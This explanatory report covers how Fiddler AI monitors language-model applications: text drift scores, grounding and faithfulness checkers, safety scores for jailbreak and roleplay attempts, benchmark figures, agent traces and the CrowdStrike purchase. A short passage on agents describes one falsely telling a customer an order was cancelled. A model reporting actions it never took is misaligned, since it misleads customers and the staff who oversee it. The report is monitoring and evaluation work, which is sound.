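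The most recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 models groups of closely related questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated runs and related questions. The test does not isolate the effect of wording, because it combines repetition with changes to the question, and 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Together, the 2026 results support Auditor's premise that one correct answer is weak evidence of reliability, but they don't suggest that current models usually fail four paraphrases out of five.

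### Measuring drift in text

Fiddler's monitoring platform looks for changes in what people ask about across the whole stream of prompts. For a number such as income, software can sort values into ranges and compare this month's counts with the baseline. Text is harder to sort because the OpenAI embeddings that Fiddler used in 2023 represented each text as 1,536 numbers, and dividing each number's values into just two ranges would create more than 10⁴⁶² combinations. Comparing average embeddings is easier but can miss a change, because prompts can shift in opposite directions without altering the average.

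Fiddler AI's *Monitoring Natural Language Processing and Computer Vision Models, Part 1* describes the company's solution. The k-means algorithm divides the baseline embeddings into a chosen number of clusters, and the software records the share of prompts in each. It then assigns each new prompt to the nearest cluster centre and recalculates the shares. Using more clusters makes the drift measure more sensitive.

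The last step compares the two sets of shares, for instance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If pᵢ is cluster i's baseline share, qᵢ is its new share and mᵢ is the average of the two, then:

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two periods have no clusters in common. If a bank chatbot's prompts shift from an even split between loans and cards to 80 percent loans and 20 percent cards, the average shares are 0.65 for loans and 0.35 for cards.

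- Baseline sum: 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.65) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.35) = 0.068
- New sum: 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.35) = 0.078
- Divergence: ½ × 0.068 + ½ × 0.078 = 0.073

Some software reports the square root of this number, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is about 0.27 here. Fiddler used the abbreviation JSD for the divergence in Part 1 of its series and for the distance in Part 3. The difference matters when setting an alert, because in this example the distance would cross a threshold of 0.1 but the divergence would not.

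Fiddler AI's *Monitoring Natural Language Processing and Computer Vision Models, Part 3* demonstrates the method on 20 Newsgroups, a public collection of texts labelled by topic. Fiddler sorted the texts into five groups (computers, items for sale, recreation, religion and science) and used 2,500 texts from all five as a baseline. It then created drift by changing the mix of groups. The drift measure stayed low while all five groups were present, rose to about 0.5 with only science and religion, reached 0.75 with religion alone, and fell again when the other groups were added back.

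According to Fiddler AI's *Quicktour*, the baseline sampled the five groups uniformly. If religion made up a fifth of the baseline, the divergence for religion alone could be at most about 0.61, so the reported 0.75 is almost certainly the distance.

Fiddler also drew a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, on which the new texts appeared in the regions for science and religion. The demonstration showed that the method can detect and locate a drastic change of topic, but it did not test a gradual change or a topic missing from the baseline. If customers start asking about cryptocurrency, for example, the software must assign their prompts to existing clusters, and each cluster's share of prompts may change little. Fiddler's current documentation, *Detecting Drift in Multi-Dimensional ML and GenAI Model Data*, says the drift score also reflects distances between cluster centres, which could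 help in such cases, and recommends starting with three to eight clusters.

### What drift misses, and the role of feedback

As with predictive models, drift can be a false alarm. The largest spike in Fiddler's demonstration, when all the texts were religious, may have been harmless. Fiddler had trained a classifier to sort the texts into the five groups, and its training data included religious texts, so it could have labelled them as accurately as before. The post gives no accuracy figures for that period.

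Harm can also occur without drift, for example if a bank raises a fee and nobody updates the chatbot's instructions. Changes of wording are also hard to detect, because embeddings are meant to place paraphrases close together. The clusters' shares would hardly move if more customers began asking for "the steps involved" in getting a student loan, the wording that led Iyer's chatbot to invent an answer. Drift monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for testing paraphrases before release. Fiddler's documentation warns that clustering may miss subtle changes that affect a model's performance.

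User feedback is meant to fill this gap. In the third stage of the workflow that Kenthapadi presented, a company sends Fiddler users' positive and negative ratings with the logged prompts. Fiddler adds the ratings to the map of embeddings, where a cluster of negative ratings points to a type of question that the model handles badly. For example, complaints about student loans would stand out even if the number of loan questions had not changed.

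The method requires enough ratings to show a pattern. If 2 percent of 1,000 users rate an answer, a company has 20 ratings across perhaps eight clusters, and the users who respond may be unusually annoyed or pleased. Where users give no feedback, Kenthapadi proposed using other models to score the prompts and answers, for example to detect personal information and toxic language. The $10 fee that Iyer's chatbot invented is neither, so detecting it would require checking the answer against the bank's documents.

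## Scoring answers for hallucination and safety, 2024 to 2026

Checking an answer against a company's own documents tests whether it is grounded. The 2024 survey that Kenthapadi co-wrote after moving to Oracle Health has a full section on grounding. Kenthapadi and his colleagues call an answer grounded if a reader could trace every claim in it to a document in a collection the user has chosen. Factuality, by contrast, means agreement with common knowledge about the world. If a bank's documents still list last year's fee, a chatbot that repeats it gives a grounded answer that is wrong. If the chatbot gives the new fee instead, its answer is true but ungrounded.

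A language model usually hasn't learned what a company's private documents contain. Many companies therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model together with the question. The survey lists three measures for such systems, which come from earlier research:

- **Context relevance:** whether the passages bear on the question.
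- **Answer faithfulness:** whether the passages support the answer.
- **Answer relevance:** whether the answer addresses the question.

The three measures help engineers find the fault. Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot about the penalty for a low balance. If the search returns passages about mortgages, context relevance is low and the search needs repair. If the search finds the right passage, but the passage gives no figure and the chatbot invents a $10 penalty, faithfulness is low. If the chatbot correctly explains how to open an account, the answer is faithful but irrelevant. An answer based on an outdated passage can still score well on all three.

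A faithful answer can also be unhelpful. Kenthapadi and colleagues note that models tuned for grounding may simply quote the retrieved documents word for word. When the search finds nothing useful, the best answer is "I don't know", and developers have to train models on such cases.

### Two ways to check grounding

The cheaper method uses a small model trained for natural language inference. Given a passage and a claim, the model estimates whether the claim must be true if the passage is. Software can check a long answer sentence by sentence, which also identifies a passage to cite for each one. The other method, LLM-as-a-judge, gives a general-purpose language model the passages and the answer with instructions to grade them.

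According to the survey, small inference models are fast enough to run while a user waits, but they often struggle with claims about time, negation and quantity. LLM judges are better at reasoning and at handling answers that summarise a text without quoting it, but they need more computing power, which makes them less practical for live checks.

The survey takes some of its examples from patients' blood pressure. In an invented record along those lines, a patient takes 10 mg of lisinopril a day and has four readings in March: 152/94 on the 2nd, 148/92 on the 9th, 138/86 on the 16th and 130/80 on the 23rd. The note for 9 March adds that the patient felt dizzy on standing. A chatbot summarises the record in four claims:

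| Claim | Does the record support it? | What a checker must do |
|---|---|---|
| The patient takes 10 mg of lisinopril a day | Yes | Match the claim to one line |
| The latest blood pressure is 148/92 | No, it is 130/80 | Put the readings in date order |
| None of the notes mentions dizziness | No, one does | Look through every note for an exception |
| Most of the upper readings were below 140 | No, two of the four were | Count the readings |

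A small inference model should handle the claim about lisinopril easily. It could well accept the claim about the latest reading, because the record does contain a reading of 148/92 and only the dates show that it isn't the latest. The risk is greater if the model receives one note at a time, since nothing in the 9 March note suggests a later reading exists. An LLM judge with the whole record can list the readings in order, search the notes and count, as the claims require, though it may still make mistakes. Neither method can check a statement about "this week's" blood pressure without today's date.

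### Fiddler's trust models

Fiddler scored answers mainly with small models, which it called trust models. Josh Rubin, Fiddler's principal AI scientist, explained why in *AI All the Way Down*, a September 2024 conference talk. He described faithfulness as a well-defined classification problem, in which developers collect answers that are and aren't faithful to a source, then train a small model to tell them apart. Such a model replies within tens of milliseconds and can run on a customer's own computers. An LLM judge is easier to adapt because it needs only written instructions, but Rubin considered it suitable mainly for later analysis of small applications. Fiddler added that its own models let customers keep their data on the premises, which matters to banks and hospitals.

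Rubin asked the audience to check an answer for faithfulness. The question was what inspired *Macbeth*, and according to the source passage, the Gunpowder Plot was part of the inspiration. The model's answer was a local legend about a brave Scottish king. Shakespeare did draw on chronicles of a real Scottish king, so the answer sounds plausible and is partly true, but nothing in the passage supports it. A reviewer who relied on general knowledge might mark it as faithful.

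In its current documentation, Fiddler describes four kinds of check:

- **Faithfulness:** a single score from 0 to 1 for the whole answer, where anything below 0.5 counts as a likely hallucination.
- **Safety:** eleven scores, nine of them for content such as hateful, violent or illegal text. The other two cover jailbreaking and roleplaying, which users employ to talk a model out of its rules.
- **Personal data:** the position and type of each item found, such as a name or card number. The software looks for 12 types by default and can look for 27, plus health information.
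- **Secrets:** passwords and access keys in about 42 known formats. This check uses fixed rules and takes less than a millisecond.

A single faithfulness score doesn't show which sentence is unsupported. A doctor who saw a low score for the summary above would still have to check all four claims against the record.

A company can use these scores for monitoring or as a guardrail. In monitoring, the application answers at once and Fiddler's software scores the exchange afterwards. Staff then look for patterns, such as a topic on which faithfulness is low. A guardrail holds the answer until the score arrives. If the score is bad, the application can show a stock reply or have the model try again. A guardrail can stop a harmful answer from reaching the user, but it delays every answer. A false alarm from a guardrail also blocks a good answer, while in monitoring it only wastes a reviewer's time.

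Before release 26.13 of its software, Fiddler based its advice on a cut-off of 0.1 between good and bad safety scores. It then recalibrated the model so that 0.5 became the default, and warned that customers who kept 0.1 would block harmless content.

According to Fiddler's *Centor Models*, the company's diagnostic tools for RAG still use outside LLMs to judge answer relevance, context relevance and faithfulness, which are the survey's three measures. Fiddler's products therefore divide the work as the survey suggests, with small models for live checks and larger ones for diagnosis.

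### Fiddler's figures and outside benchmarks

The company published its own comparison in April 2025. Fiddler's *Enterprise Guardrails Benchmarks Analysis* (2025) covers two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Azure AI Content Safety, and Ragas, a software package that used GPT-4o as a judge. The results for faithfulness were:

| Checker | F1 | AUC | Time per check | Cost per million characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
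| Fiddler | 0.84 | 0.89 | 120 ms | $0.014 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.80 | not available | 260 ms | $0.10 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0.74 | not available | 165 ms | $0.38 |
| Ragas with GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.82 | 8,200 ms | $0.04 |

AUC is the chance that a checker gives a randomly chosen bad answer a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Fiddler reported higher AUCs for its safety model, 0.98 for jailbreak attempts and 0.96 for toxic text. Fiddler ranked first in all three results.

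On these figures, speed is a stronger argument for small models than price. The GPT-4o judge cost less than three times as much as Fiddler's model but took 68 times as long, and few customers would wait eight seconds for each reply. The judge was also less accurate, although the survey had described LLMs as better at reasoning. Both findings could be right if the test contained few claims about dates, exceptions or counts, but Fiddler gave no results by type of claim.

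Fiddler said that it tested the products on public datasets and that none of the examples appeared in its training data, but it did not name the datasets, so outsiders can't repeat the test. It reported each product's "best F1", which normally means the result at the most favourable threshold. This favours a checker with continuous scores over the cloud services, which offer only low, medium and high. Fiddler also advertises response times under 100 milliseconds in the report, but the report's table gives 105 to 120. Fiddler's *Guardrails FAQ* repeats the lower figure, and adds that distance and surges in use can cause longer delays and that the guardrails support only English.

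There appears to be no independent test of Fiddler's scores. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) compares hallucination detectors across six applications, including LLM judges and HHEM, a small detector from Vectara. It also includes the Trustworthy Language Model, which is a Cleanlab product unrelated to Fiddler's trust models. Vectara's leaderboard has used HHEM since 2023 to measure how often different LLMs hallucinate. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues report that LLMs still frequently contradict relevant passages or add unsupported information. They developed another benchmark because of the limitations of existing detectors.

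Companies' comparisons tend to favour their own products. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* describes the company's own checker as accurate and finds that Google's and Microsoft's lag behind. Third-party tests are more useful. IBM Research reported in *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* that IBM's models held six of the top ten places on GuardBench, which it described as the first independent benchmark of guardrail models.

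A small software project gives some outside support for the choice of small models. *Published benchmark results* reports tests on RAGTruth, a public collection of answers used to test hallucination detectors. Two small inference models, combined by taking the lower of their scores, reached an AUC of 0.844, against 0.846 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. The small models were tested on 2,700 cases but the judge on only 300, so the judge's true AUC could easily be several hundredths higher or lower. The project advertises a cost 250 times lower, but its listed prices of $0.0004 and $0.05 per check differ by a factor of 125. Both AUCs are lower than the 0.89 that Fiddler reported, but this does not show that Fiddler's model is better, because the test sets may differ in difficulty.

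### When few answers are wrong

Fiddler tested its models on balanced samples, with equal numbers of good and bad answers. In daily use, bad answers may be much rarer, and that changes what an alert means. In an invented example, a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 3 percent are ungrounded. A detector catches 80 percent of the ungrounded answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
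|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Grounded | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 725 | 9,275 | 10,000 |

Only 240 of the 725 alerts, or 33 percent, are correct. On a balanced sample, 94 percent of the same detector's alerts would be correct and its F1 would be 0.86, slightly better than Fiddler's published score. On the chatbot's real traffic, its F1 is 0.47 because good answers outnumber bad ones 32 to 1, so the same false-positive rate produces many more false alerts for each correct one.

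This detector would still be useful for monitoring. Staff who read the 725 flagged answers would find 240 ungrounded ones, compared with about 22 in 725 answers chosen at random. It is harder to justify as a guardrail, because it would block two good answers for every bad one and still let 60 bad ones through. A bank might accept that for questions about fees but not for general enquiries.

A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more errors. If the detector flagged only 1 percent of good answers and caught 60 percent of bad ones, it would raise 277 alerts, 65 percent of them correct, but miss 120 ungrounded answers. No threshold is best for every use, so a company needs to know how the detector performs on its own traffic. This takes work to measure because a random sample of 300 answers from this chatbot would contain only about nine ungrounded ones, too few to measure what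 share of them the detector catches.

### Agents and the Centor models

Fiddler later renamed its trust models Centor. The company advertises more than 80 measures and response times under 80 milliseconds. Small specialist models can fail on inputs unlike their training data, a known weakness that a newer feature addresses. According to Fiddler, when Centor detects such an input, it passes the case to a larger general-purpose model that Fiddler hosts. This helps only if Centor recognises that the input is unfamiliar, and a patient's record with a wrong date may look ordinary.

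Fiddler also extended its monitoring to AI agents. An agent's final message may reveal little about the steps it took, so Fiddler's software records a trace, a log with a separate entry for each step of the task. If an agent tells a customer that it has cancelled an order, but the trace contains no request to the ordering system, staff can see that the message is false. Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, describes how developers use the platform to identify the step that went wrong, and to compare models and settings before launch to find the least risky combination.

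Scoring every step makes false alarms more likely. If a checker wrongly flags 5 percent of good steps, and its mistakes are independent, a 20-step task with no errors has a 64 percent chance of raising at least one alert (1 − 0.95²⁰). A trace is firm evidence of which tools an agent used but weaker evidence of why it used them, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its choice.

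### The sale to CrowdStrike

Fiddler raised $30 million in a Series C round. CrowdStrike then announced, on 2 November 2026, that it had agreed to buy Fiddler and Dreadnode, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. CrowdStrike did not disclose the prices. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, cites a Wall Street Journal report of $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode, mostly in cash.

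CrowdStrike plans to sell Fiddler's technology as Falcon Observe, part of its Falcon security platform. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, called Fiddler "the flight recorder for every agent" and said that a company can't answer a regulator with "the model did it". CrowdStrike (2026) also promises that customers will be able to prove an agent stayed within its task. A complete trace could support such a proof if the limits are precise, such as a rule that the agent may use only three named tools, but proof would be much harder for a task as broad as "help the customer".

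The purchase had apparently not closed by early December 2026. CrowdStrike expected to complete it and release Falcon Observe in the fourth quarter of its 2027 financial year. The third quarter ended on 31 October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026), so the fourth runs to the end of January 2027. CrowdStrike held $5.37 billion in cash at the end of October, so it could easily afford the reported price.

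### Kenthapadi's part in this work

Several ideas behind these products appear in Kenthapadi's publications. In his 2023 talk, he proposed using models to score prompts and answers when users gave no feedback, and placing a safety layer between a model and its users. The survey made the case for small, fast grounding checks two months before Rubin's talk. It also described how to choose which exchanges to send to a stronger model when cost or time is limited. Centor's handling of unfamiliar inputs also addresses this problem.

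That overlap does not mean that Fiddler's designs came from him. He wrote the survey after leaving Fiddler, and it cites grounding checks that Microsoft and Google already offered. The only Fiddler product it mentions is Auditor, the testing tool from 2023. Kenthapadi may have worked on early trust models before he left, but his name does not appear in Fiddler's descriptions of them.

Fiddler's later work is further from anything Kenthapadi published. The survey described AI agents as an open challenge and called for new ways to monitor them, but it did not propose the step-by-step traces that Fiddler later sold. After he left, Fiddler published its accuracy figures, introduced the Centor name and agreed to the CrowdStrike sale.
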